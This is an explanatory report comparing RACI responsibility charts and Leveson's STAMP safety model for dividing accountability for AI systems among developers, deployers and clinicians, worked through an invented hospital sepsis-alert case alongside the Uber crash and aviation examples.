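# Dividing responsibility for AI systems among developers, deployers and practitioners: what RACI and STAMP can and cannot assign

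## The three roles and the senses of responsibility

Dividing responsibility for an AI system means deciding who must do what to keep it safe and who must answer for any harm it does. At least three parties are usually involved. One organisation (the developer) builds the system, another (the deployer) puts it to use, and a professional such as a doctor or driver (the practitioner) relies on its output in a particular case. Two established methods for dividing responsibility predate the current wave of AI. RACI, a chart from business management, names one accountable party for each task. STAMP, the engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, treats safety as a question of who controls what. It is less clear whether either method can determine who answers for what when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data.

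Responsibility for an AI system is hard to assign, even in principle, partly because so many people contribute to it. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands". Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe what feeds into a typical machine-learning system: training data that several organisations may have gathered, open-source tools, cloud services, and an environment that keeps changing after release. They think it infeasible to document every decision that could affect safety. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system or controls the chain from end to end. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, who then have the responsibility without the practical control.

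British healthcare has not yet settled how to divide responsibility for AI. One topic of the MHRA's consultation, *Regulation of AI in healthcare*, was how the parties deploying AI medical devices manage responsibility and liability between them. Of the 761 respondents, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), though respondents chose to take part and may not represent wider opinion. The commission advising the MHRA published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, which the government announced in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They include a "shared-responsibility model" that, by HTN's account, covers healthcare providers, professionals and regulators as well as manufacturers. HSSIB, England's health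 safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* because managing AI's safety implications is not one organisation's job. It also welcomed "clear lines of accountability". Both aims are reasonable, but calling responsibility "shared" leaves open who does which share, so a method is still needed to decide that.

### Developer, deployer, practitioner

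The developer is the organisation that designs, trains and supplies the AI model or system. The EU AI Act calls it the "provider". Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. So a company that commissions a system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is a provider, even if its staff wrote none of it.

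The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses the system in its own work. The Act describes a deployer as using the system "under its authority" and excludes private, non-professional use.

The practitioner is the person with domain expertise who uses the system's output in a particular case, such as a clinician or the safety driver in a self-driving car. The Act's list of "operators" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but has no separate entry for this person. A hospital doctor normally works under the hospital's authority, which makes the hospital the deployer. A doctor in sole practice who buys an AI tool would be both deployer and practitioner, since the Act allows an individual to be a deployer.

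An organisation can also hold more than one role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software industry group, gives the example of a cybersecurity company that writes AI software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own systems, which makes it both developer and deployer. Under the Act, an operator with more than one role must meet the obligations of all of them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 83* explains. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, needed explicit rules for less obvious overlaps. A platform counts as the deployer when its own AI answers the public, and a developer counts as the deployer when it tests its own system before release or leaks what users gave it.

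A role can also pass from one party to another. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, if a customer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it "high-risk" under the Act, the customer becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with the new one. A hospital could therefore start as a deployer and take on a developer's duties by deciding to use the system for a new purpose.

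A fourth party, the integrator, often sits between the developer and the deployer. It takes a model that someone else trained, connects it to an application or fine-tunes it (trains it further on narrower material), and sells the result. The Act's term is "downstream provider", which also covers a company that integrates its own model. The integrator looks like the developer to the hospital but is a customer of the model's maker. BSA describes what each party typically knows. The developer knows how it built the model but little about how others use it. The integrator knows what it changed but usually has no direct view of the original training or the later use. The deployer knows the facts of its own use but seldom anything first-hand about the training. BSA concludes that duties should fit the role, so that no company is required to do something outside its control. Software companies have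 an obvious interest in that conclusion, but BSA's description of what each party knows agrees with *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which reports that no single party has the complete picture.

### Actor A is responsible for occurrence O

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan et al., 2025) starts from a sentence with three parts: "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". A can be an individual, an institution or an AI-based system. O can be a decision, action or omission by people or institutions, the corresponding output (or missing output) of a machine, or a consequence such as an injury. The phrase "is responsible for" also has several meanings, so naming the parties does not settle what it means to call one of them responsible.

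Saying that an actor is responsible for O is of little use if O is too broad. If O is "the safety of the system", for example, nearly everyone is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the example of an AI tool that reads X-ray images. One actor may be responsible for acting on the tool's diagnosis, and another for the threshold at which the model learned to class an image as high-risk. These are separate occurrences, so a different actor may need to be named for each.

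For the middle slot Porter and colleagues borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who sorted out the meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer quotes it in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, and it supplies an example of each sense:

- Role responsibility: as captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. It was his job.
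- Causal responsibility: he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He himself blamed the winter storms, and in this sense a storm can be responsible too.
- Legal responsibility: a criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court for the loss of life and property.
- Moral responsibility: he is to blame for the deaths.

Hart's own list grouped legal and moral responsibility under "liability", which Porter and colleagues split in two. His fourth sense was capacity, as when the doctors in the story judge the captain sane enough to be responsible for his actions. Porter and colleagues take capacity for granted in the people they discuss.

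Porter and colleagues then give tests for these senses of responsibility. An actor is causally responsible if it was one of the causes of the outcome, meaning that its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Role responsibility covers tasks, legal duties and moral duties, and the test is whether the assignment is fair, meaning clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. Legal responsibility depends on the branch of law. For negligence, the most common route in common-law countries, the actor must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Moral responsibility has two levels, attributability and blame. An outcome is attributable to an actor who helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise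 and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the actor failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. On this account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame.

Someone can be responsible for an outcome in one sense but not in another, as an invented shipping accident in the preprint by Porter and colleagues shows. An operator on shore is controlling a crewless ship remotely. The operator sees a collision coming, but the connection drops before they can send a command. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system, which fails to detect the other vessel because salt has covered the camera lenses, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The missing command is one of the causes of the collision, and the operator had a legal duty to steer clear. But sending the command was impossible,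 so Porter and colleagues hold that the operator is not morally responsible for failing to send it, though they leave open whether raising an alarm would have helped. The uncleaned cameras are different, because the companies behind the ship could have foreseen that danger and acted on it.

In general, causing a harm is necessary for being morally responsible for it, and holding a duty is necessary for being legally liable, but neither is enough alone. (There are some legal exceptions. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having caused anything.) This is why Porter and colleagues object to a line in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics that says responsibility and liability should "always" attach to actors according to their role in the system's life cycle. Harm may still follow when people do everything their roles require. A careful chart of roles can therefore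 be used to answer the first of Hart's questions, but the last two remain partly open.

### Responsibility and accountability

Many writers use "accountability" as a synonym for responsibility, or for good conduct generally. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. The most useful definition here is a narrow one from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body or a boss. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need not follow every time, but Bovens insists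 that they be possible, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Publishing test results, for example, is a form of transparency, and it becomes part of accountability when a particular body can question the publisher about them.

Role responsibility is therefore a duty an actor has before anything happens, whereas accountability, in Bovens's sense, means having to answer to someone afterwards. Either can exist without the other. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two people meet and marry because a third did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. The third person is causally responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ask them to explain it. RACI charts use "Accountable" in another sense, for the one person who has the final yes or no over a task. A chart can name that person without specifying who may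 question them.

### What a learned component is

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule. A simple program for spotting serious infection might raise an alarm whenever a patient's temperature is above 38 °C and heart rate is above 90. If the alarm is wrong, someone can find the line of code and ask who wrote it. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers (the Act's phrase is "learnable parameters"), supply past cases, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit those cases. People still decide which data to use and what counts as success, but nobody writes the rule linking inputs to outputs. Porter and colleagues call such systems "under-specified" and expect more uncertainty about what they will do than with traditional software. Engineers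 often use the technique because they lack a specification. Ryan and colleagues give the example of recognising road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light. Hardly anyone could write that task out as a set of rules, and for the same reason it is hard to check that a system does it correctly in every situation where it will be used. Some learned components also keep changing after release.

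### The sepsis alert

The running example is an invented case in which a vendor trains and sells an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert contains a learned component that reads a patient's records and produces a risk score. A hospital buys the alert, installs it and sets the threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. A clinician on the ward, who may or may not see an alarm, decides on treatment. The vendor is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the clinician is the practitioner.

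Four views give different advice about such a case. Advocates of RACI would give each task one accountable party. Followers of STAMP would work out who controls what and assign responsibility accordingly. Some requirements engineers would assign a duty only to someone able to meet it. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that learned components create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible, and that assigning roles cannot close it. The views differ on five questions: whether anyone can have an adequate model of a learned component, whether practitioners can exercise the control that others assign to them, whether duties still hold across organisational boundaries, who is answerable after harm, and whether analysts who use these methods reach the same results.

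## One accountable party for each task: the RACI view

Advocates of RACI would begin the sepsis case by listing the tasks that keep the alert safe and naming one accountable post for each. Managers call this kind of technique responsibility charting. RACI's origins are "murky", according to Smartsheet's *A Comprehensive Project Management Guide for Everything RACI*, a software vendor's handbook. Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)* states the rules most clearly.

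Smith and Erwin present RACI charting as a way to clear up misunderstandings about people's roles. A person's idea of their own job can differ from what colleagues expect of them, and what the person actually does may match neither. So the people involved fill in the chart together, ideally in a group of four to ten, and work through their differences until they agree.

### The rules

A RACI chart is a grid with a row for each task or decision and a column for each role. The letters in the cells have fixed meanings:

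- R (Responsible) marks whoever does the work. Several people may share it.
- A (Accountable) marks the person who answers for the task and can approve or veto it. Every task must have an A, and no task may have more than one.
- C (Consulted) marks people who must give their views before the decision. Communication runs both ways.
- I (Informed) marks people who hear about the decision afterwards. Communication runs one way.

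The same role can be both accountable (A) and responsible (R) for a task, but the two can also be split. In Smith and Erwin's sample chart for the care of a family dog, one person is accountable for feeding the dog and another feeds it.

Other organisations use slightly different rules. The *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* from UCSF, a Californian university, discourages more than one R per row and suggests a lower-case "r" for helpers. The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, describes the R as the person "on the line if nothing happens". Smith and Erwin connect inaction with the A instead, saying that if a row has no A, nobody suffers any personal consequence when the job isn't done. A hospital would need to decide which letter covers inaction before it relied on the chart for a sepsis alert, since one of the main dangers is an alarm that never sounds.

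Smith and Erwin also advise charting a process that is well defined and not about to change. It should contain 10 to 25 activities, each beginning with a verb such as "approve" or "inspect". The columns should show roles instead of names so that the chart stays accurate when staff change. Accountability should sit at the lowest feasible level, and "authority must accompany accountability". This last rule matters later in the report because it disqualifies anyone who would take the blame for a task but couldn't say no to it.

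### The case for a single owner

The best argument for RACI is that harm can occur when everyone does their part but nobody is accountable for the result. Suppose the sepsis alert produces so many false alarms that nurses stop looking at it. The vendor tested the model, the IT department installed it, the ward staff filed complaints and a committee discussed them. They all did what their jobs required, but nobody had the job of deciding whether to change the threshold, so it stays the same for a year. More diligence from each person wouldn't fix this, because someone has to be accountable for the decision.

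Making two people accountable for a task can be as bad as making no one accountable. UConn's *How to Do RACI Charting and Analysis* (2017) warns that if several people hold the accountable role (the A), each feels entitled to the final say on how to do the work. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "responsibility is null when nobody knows who is responsible". Mill also thought that dividing responsibility weakens it even when it is real, so one person should receive all the praise and blame.

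AI work seems especially exposed to this problem because so many departments take part in it. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* lists privacy, cybersecurity, IT, ethics, product, marketing, legal and compliance staff among those who share AI governance within organisations. Crowe's *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* describes a participant in a webinar for financial firms who had an AI committee but nobody willing to sign off on risk. The anecdote comes from a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, but it is the situation RACI's advocates have in mind.

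Not everyone agrees that there should be a single owner. CSIRO's *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, from Australia's national science agency, recommends making each person in the system's life cycle accountable for its outcome "at their particular role", with contracts to fix the boundaries. CSIRO concedes that such contracts can be complex and can make staff reluctant to help outside their role. The two approaches are compatible on individual tasks, since each role could be accountable for its own. They differ over the final outcome, for which CSIRO makes many people accountable and RACI only one. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that naming an owner matters less than designing decision rights and managerial authority. Smith and Erwin could accept most of this, since they also want the accountable party to have authority. But giving someone real power over a vendor's product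 takes a hospital much longer than marking them with an A in a RACI chart.

### RACI as a pattern of causes

Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner, computer scientists in Munich, have tried to make RACI precise enough to check against the design of a system. They use structural causal models, which are sets of variables joined by cause and effect. Formally, each model is a triple M = (U, V, F). U contains the exogenous variables, whose values the modeller takes as given. V contains the endogenous variables, which the model explains, and F contains a function for each endogenous variable that computes its value from the other variables. When the model is drawn, an arrow means that one variable influences another, and leaving an arrow out is a strong claim that it doesn't.

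*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) translates RACI into such a drawing. Its central chain is AA → A → M → E. The accountable agent (AA) instructs another agent (A, here the one who does the task), whose action produces an effect (E) through a mediator (M). The drawing must also include the people consulted, a variable for the outcome of their discussion, and the people informed of the effect. For the sepsis threshold, the hospital's clinical lead would be AA, the technician who enters the number would be A, the threshold setting would be M, and an alarm or the lack of one would be E.

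To run the check, the analyst picks the event that matters, lists the people or organisations that could answer for it (machines don't qualify), chooses a definition of accountability, and looks for that definition's pattern in the model of the system. If the pattern is missing, someone has to change the system or choose another definition. The pattern also shows what to record. For RACI, that includes who gave the instruction and the outcome of the consultation, which most technical logs would leave out.

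The model can also rule people out. *Designing Accountable Systems* uses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was distracted. In a simplified version, the car changes course (T) if the software (S), the emergency brake (E) or the driver (D) acts:

T = S or E or D

The car hits the pedestrian if T is false. When all three inputs (S, E and D) are false, there is a collision. Switching D, the driver's input, to true prevents it, so the driver's inaction was a cause. If the driver has no influence on the car, then T = S or E, and switching D to true changes nothing. In that design the driver is not a cause and therefore cannot be accountable, even if a RACI chart assigns them that role.

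The Munich group reached opposite verdicts on the same crash, so it is less clear what the model shows about RACI itself. In 2020, Kacianka and colleagues found that the case fitted the RACI pattern "very nicely". Their model included Uber hiring and training the driver, experts writing the operating procedures, and the report to the police afterwards. They found it hard to separate the effects of the driver from those of the developers who disabled the emergency braking, but called Uber's accountability unambiguous because it stood above both. A year later, *Designing Accountable Systems* concluded that the car could not be accountable in RACI's sense, because the model had no variables for consultation and discussion does not translate well to a system that acts in real time.

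One model covers the organisation that prepared the test drive, and the other covers control of the car in the moments before the crash. RACI fits the months of preparation much better than the final seconds. The verdict against Uber in the 2020 model also depends partly on how the group drew it. If one company sits at the top and every arrow leads down from it, changing that company will always change the outcome. Kacianka and colleagues admit that this kind of modelling is "highly subjective", and its main benefit is probably that it forces people to state their assumptions so that others can dispute them.

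*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018), an earlier paper by the same pair, redefines the RACI letters to suit machines. R is whatever entity caused the outcome, which may be a machine. A is the person or institution that knows about the machine's actions and can change them, and C is whoever built and set up the machine. In the paper's worked example, which fills gaps in the facts of the Uber crash with assumptions, A is Uber. This definition of A is stricter than the usual one because a job title isn't enough. For the sepsis alert, a vendor that never sees how its product behaves on the ward would not qualify, and neither would a hospital that cannot alter or switch off the alert.

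### Where published matrices put the A

Several researchers have drawn up RACI matrices for AI. Engel and Duske (2025), in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, based theirs on a literature review and interviews with nine AI governance leaders from multinational organisations. They favour centralising accountability with top executives and spreading the work among specialised AI roles. Smith and Erwin, by contrast, advise placing accountability at the lowest possible level. An executive has the authority to stop a deployment but may know little about the model, and the data scientists who understand it often lack that authority.

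*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) presents a matrix of eight activities and seven roles for an AI tool that decides on short-term bank loans. The paper describes software, also called HADA, that lets bank staff question and steer such tools. Experts from credit risk, compliance and data science checked the list of roles in three workshops, but Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta call the matrix just one illustrative arrangement. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix of six tasks and six parties for models that predict groundwater levels in a dry region of north-western China. The paper reports no interviews or trial of the matrix.

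| Task | A in Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta | A in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No row for training data | Data providers |
| Building the model | Data scientist | Model developers |
| Approving deployment | Business manager | No row |
| Outcomes | Business manager, for each loan decision | Water bureau, for water allocation and ecological impact; agriculture ministry, for irrigation quotas |
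| Complaints | Value and ethics manager, for ethics concerns | Water bureau |

Both matrices make the organization that uses the model accountable (A) for outcomes. The bank's software is responsible (R) for each loan decision, but a manager is accountable for it. The water bureau is accountable for how it allocates water, even if it relied on a poor prediction. Neither matrix has a row for monitoring a model's accuracy after release.

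The bank's matrix also follows the one-A rule but still has problems. It gives the business manager the A for approving deployment and lists the chief credit officer only as informed, yet the accompanying list of roles gives that officer "final sign-off" on new deployments. Under Smith and Erwin's rule, the A belongs to whoever can veto. Elsewhere, the matrix gives the software itself the A for creating work tickets. The tickets may not matter much, but software can't face consequences, so that task has no accountable party in any useful sense.

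A more serious problem appears in the scenario that Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta scripted to demonstrate their system. A data scientist discovers that adding applicants' postal codes reduces credit losses. Postal codes correlate with income, so the new version may treat people from poorer areas unfairly, and nobody notices until a customer complains. The matrix helps explain why, although it has the correct number of As throughout. The value and ethics manager has no letter in the row for optimising the tool and only an I in the row for approving deployment, so the person best placed to object hears about the change after the decision. A C in either row would have given them a chance to object earlier.

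The groundwater matrix has a different weakness, which is that some of its rows, such as "Data Quality" and "Model Development", are topics more than actions. Smith and Erwin advise against charting anything so general. If a sensor fails and the developers fill the gap with a bad estimate, it is hard to tell whether the fault belongs in the data providers' row or the developers'. In the row for complaints, the public has the R, which seems to leave people to resolve their own complaints.

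### A matrix for the sepsis alert

The matrix below applies the same rules to the sepsis alert. The case is invented, and the letters are a proposal. Where the vendor or the hospital has the A, a particular post within that organization would hold it. The last column shows who else has a reasonable claim to the A.

| Task | Vendor | Hospital | Clinician | Other candidate for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
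| Select the training data | A/R | I | – | None |
| Validate the model before sale | A/R | I | – | None |
| Test the alert on local patients and approve its use | C | A/R | C | None |
| Set the local threshold | C | A/R | C | None |
| Monitor missed cases and false alarms | R | A/R | C | Vendor |
| Update the model | A/R | C | I | Hospital |
| Decide on a patient's treatment | – | – | A/R | Hospital |

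The first four rows are easy to assign because in each, one party has both the knowledge and the power to act. The vendor chose the training data. The hospital has the local records, decides whether to switch the alert on and enters the threshold.

Monitoring is harder to assign to one party. The hospital finds out which patients had sepsis, but the vendor can compare many hospitals and is the only one able to retrain the model. The natural solution is to split the row, making the hospital accountable for detecting and reporting a fall in accuracy and the vendor accountable for investigating it. The hospital should also decide whether to turn the alert off in the meantime, because it can do so without anyone else's consent.

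Splitting a task also helps with updates, since the vendor can be accountable for releasing a new version and the hospital for installing it. But this works only if the hospital can refuse the update. If the model runs on the vendor's servers and changes overnight, the hospital would be accountable for a change it had no authority to refuse.

In the treatment row, the clinician has the final say and so gets the A under the usual rules. The bank's matrix would suggest a manager instead, but the bank's software makes the decision, while the sepsis software only advises. Accountability is harder to assign when the alarm doesn't sound for a patient. The clinician may never have considered sepsis, and nobody at the vendor or the hospital decided anything about this particular patient. The alarm stayed silent because of a score and a threshold that different parties had set months earlier. Adding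 a row for "respond to patients without an alarm" and giving the clinician the A would assign the clinician a task that the hospital bought the alert to help with.

### What the matrix takes for granted

A matrix like this assumes that people can list the tasks in advance. Smith and Erwin acknowledge this when they advise against charting a process that will soon change. They also regard fewer than ten activities as a sign that the process is too narrowly defined, and the matrices for loans, groundwater and sepsis all fall below that number. Adding rows is easy if the missing tasks are known, but it is harder with a learned component because some tasks become apparent only after the system behaves unexpectedly. Smith and Erwin recommend revisiting the chart periodically, which helps with slow changes but may be too late for the first patient affected by a new fault.

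The method also assumes that someone has the authority to assign the tasks. Within a single department, a manager can settle a dispute over who is accountable. Across a whole company, that authority can be weak. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), a study of a responsible-AI assessment in a global company, describes friction between corporate standards and local realities over enforcement and autonomy. A hospital and its vendor have no common manager. Smith and Erwin allow suppliers and customers on a chart, and car makers agree on responsibility matrices with their suppliers, but the role a chart gives a vendor is binding only if the vendor has agreed to it.

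Finally, the holder of the A must be able to change the outcome. Even without a full causal model, the hospital can apply the test from *Designing Accountable Systems* by asking, for each A, whether the result would have changed if its holder had acted differently. If not, the A is assigned to the wrong party. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a person may have some influence on an outcome and still lack the time or information to use it.

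### Tasks that interact

A common objection to RACI is that a matrix lists tasks but not the interactions between them. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 60 after careful testing. The vendor then releases an update that ranks patients more accurately but gives lower scores overall, so a patient who would have scored 65 now scores 55 and no alarm sounds. The patient is harmed even though everyone marked accountable in the matrix did their task. The vendor validated the update properly, the hospital's threshold was right for the model it had tested, and the clinician had no alarm to act on.

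RACI's defenders could reasonably reply that the hospital should add a row, "Recheck the threshold before installing an update", since Smith and Erwin count a missing action as a fault in the chart. The hospital could also name one of its posts as owner of the integrated system, accountable for how the model, the threshold and the ward's routine work together. The vendor would have to consult this person before each release. Smith and Erwin also suggest a more detailed table that lists each task's inputs and outputs and where they come from. If the threshold row listed "scores from the current model" as an input, anyone planning an update could see that the threshold depended on that model.

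This answers much of the objection, since someone is now responsible for looking for interactions. But the new row is nearly as broad as "the safety of the system". The owner needs a method for finding the interactions that matter, and RACI offers only listing inputs and outputs and asking colleagues what is missing. The owner also needs the power to delay the vendor's update, which only the vendor can grant the hospital.

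## Responsibility follows control: the STAMP view

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) starts from the interactions that a RACI matrix leaves out, such as those between the vendor's updates, the hospital's threshold and the ward's habits. Leveson argues that traditional safety engineers look for the part that failed, so they miss accidents in which every part worked as designed.

In their handbook on applying STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled a landing, but the legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software engineers had also decided to start the program early, to even out the load on the processor. As a result, the software registered a false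 signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft could still have crashed even if a chart had named one accountable person each for the legs, the sensors and the software, leaving no gaps.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning it comes from how a system's parts interact in a particular setting, so nobody can find it by inspecting one part. The vendor can measure how well its sepsis model ranks past patients, but whether the alert is safe also depends on the threshold, the number of staff on the ward and what they do when an alarm sounds.

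If safety comes from interactions, someone or something has to keep them within limits. In STAMP, such a limit is a safety constraint, a condition on behaviour that must hold to prevent a given loss. For example, a ferry must not leave port with its car-deck doors open. After an accident, investigators who use STAMP look for the constraint the system violated and ask why the controls meant to enforce it were inadequate.

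A constraint on a whole system is too broad to assign to anyone, so engineers break it down. In one of Leveson's examples, a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature. The designers choose to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. They then decide whether software or a physical interlock will enforce this narrower constraint. Organisations can divide constraints in the same way. One group might analyse hazards, its manager might make sure it has the skills and authority to do so, and senior managers might set the budget and check that designers use the results. Each duty is then to enforce a stated condition, which is much more specific than "the safety of the system".

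The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In a regulated industry the legislature is at the top, followed by regulators, company managers and operators, with the physical process at the bottom. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a machine, and its commands can be laws, budgets, work instructions or electrical signals. A command arrow on the diagram doesn't mean the command will be obeyed. Leveson and Thomas point out that air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, but pilots can refuse an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it.

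### Four conditions for control

Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that a controller must meet to control a process:

- Goal: the controller has a constraint to enforce.
- Action: the controller can affect the state of the process.
- Observability: the controller can find out the state of the process.
- Model: the controller has a process model, which represents the state of the process and how that state can change.

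A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and target temperatures and a rule or two about how heating changes the room's temperature. Air traffic control needs a far larger model. Managers need one too. An oil refinery manager, for instance, has to know the condition of the safety equipment and how well the staff are trained.

The last two conditions are easy to confuse. Feedback gives the controller a reading, and the model allows the controller to interpret it and predict the effect of acting on it. A hospital might receive a monthly count of the sepsis cases its alert missed and still not know whether lowering the threshold by five points would help.

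The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry, had the authority to keep the ship in port. He ordered it to leave because he thought the car-deck doors were shut, but they were open. Leveson finds that mismatches like this, between a controller's process model and the real state of the process, usually explain accidents in which no component failed.

RACI's advocates accept part of this. Smith and Erwin's rule about authority and the Munich group's causal test both amount to the action condition. Kacianka and Pretschner's 2018 definition of "accountable" adds knowledge of what the machine does, which is close to observability. The model condition goes further than any of them. A person could be able to switch off an alert and see plenty of data about it, but still be unable to control it because they don't understand how it behaves.

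STAMP therefore predicts that any duty will fail sooner or later if its holder lacks one of the four conditions, however conscientious the holder is. Anyone can check for this before an accident by going through the duties one at a time. The check is easy when a condition is plainly absent, such as when no feedback channel exists, and harder when a condition is only partly met. Leveson concedes that no process model is ever complete and asks only that it be complete enough to keep the system within its constraints. It is much less clear how complete the model must be for a learned component, even with PHASE, an adaptation of STPA to AI.

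### STPA and the aircraft brakes

STPA is the hazard analysis built on STAMP, and engineers use it before an accident. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so that "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
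2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why people or machines might fail to carry out a safe one.

The third step uses a fixed list of four kinds of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with a computer that brakes an aircraft automatically:

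- The controller doesn't give a command that is needed. The computer fails to brake on landing.
- The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the context. The computer brakes during a normal take-off.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer brakes too long after touchdown.
- The controller stops a command too soon or continues it for too long. The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

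Analysts must keep an item on this list even if a backup exists. The pilots could brake by hand, but Leveson and Thomas keep the computer's failure to brake in the analysis because the backup may not work when needed. By the same rule, a hospital would have to count a missed sepsis alarm even if a nurse would probably notice the patient anyway.

Duties enter the analysis in the second step. In the braking example, one constraint is that the aircraft must slow down fast enough, and soon enough, after landing or abandoning a take-off. The engineers divide this among the wheel brakes, the braking computer and the flight crew. For each duty, they ask what its holder must know in order to carry it out, which gives the process model. Then they ask what signal could supply that knowledge, which gives the feedback. Leveson and Thomas work through three of the computer's duties:

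| Duty of the braking computer | What its process model must include | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew ask | Whether the crew have asked for braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit (a motion sensor) |
| Brake automatically after landing or an abandoned take-off | Whether the aircraft has landed; whether the crew have abandoned the take-off | Weight on the wheels; angle of the throttle lever |

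The flight crew's duties also determine what feedback they need. One duty is to monitor the computer and brake by hand if it malfunctions, so the computer has to report its faults to them. A RACI matrix would record the duty but not the feedback it requires. If the designers left out the fault signal, the crew would be accountable for responding to a malfunction they might not be able to detect.

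The derivation also shows that engineers can assign duties before the control exists, then design the feedback to support them. So "responsibility follows control" describes only half of the method. If a hospital ought to decide which updates it installs, the vendor can build a way for the hospital to refuse them.

Feedback can also be wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. Both the pilots and the automatic system had an incorrect process model of the aircraft.

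### What developers and operators must tell each other

Leveson's general control structure has two halves, one for developing a system and one for operating it, each with its own chain of managers and regulators. An aircraft manufacturer may directly control only the development half, but safety in flight depends on both, so information has to pass between them.

The manufacturer must tell operators how to fly the aircraft safely and what operating conditions it assumed in its hazard analysis, and operators must report back on how the aircraft performs over its lifetime. The assumptions are probably the easiest part to leave out. Leveson gives the example of heart pacemakers, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children. The original hazard analysis didn't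 cover this use, so it needed to be redone. A sepsis model trained on adults could have the same problem if a hospital used it in a children's ward.

Leveson borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" from Jacques Leplat for cases where one part of a system changes and related parts don't. The Ariane 5 rocket kept the Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different path, and it was lost shortly after launch. The sepsis update also changed one part, the model, while leaving the threshold as it was.

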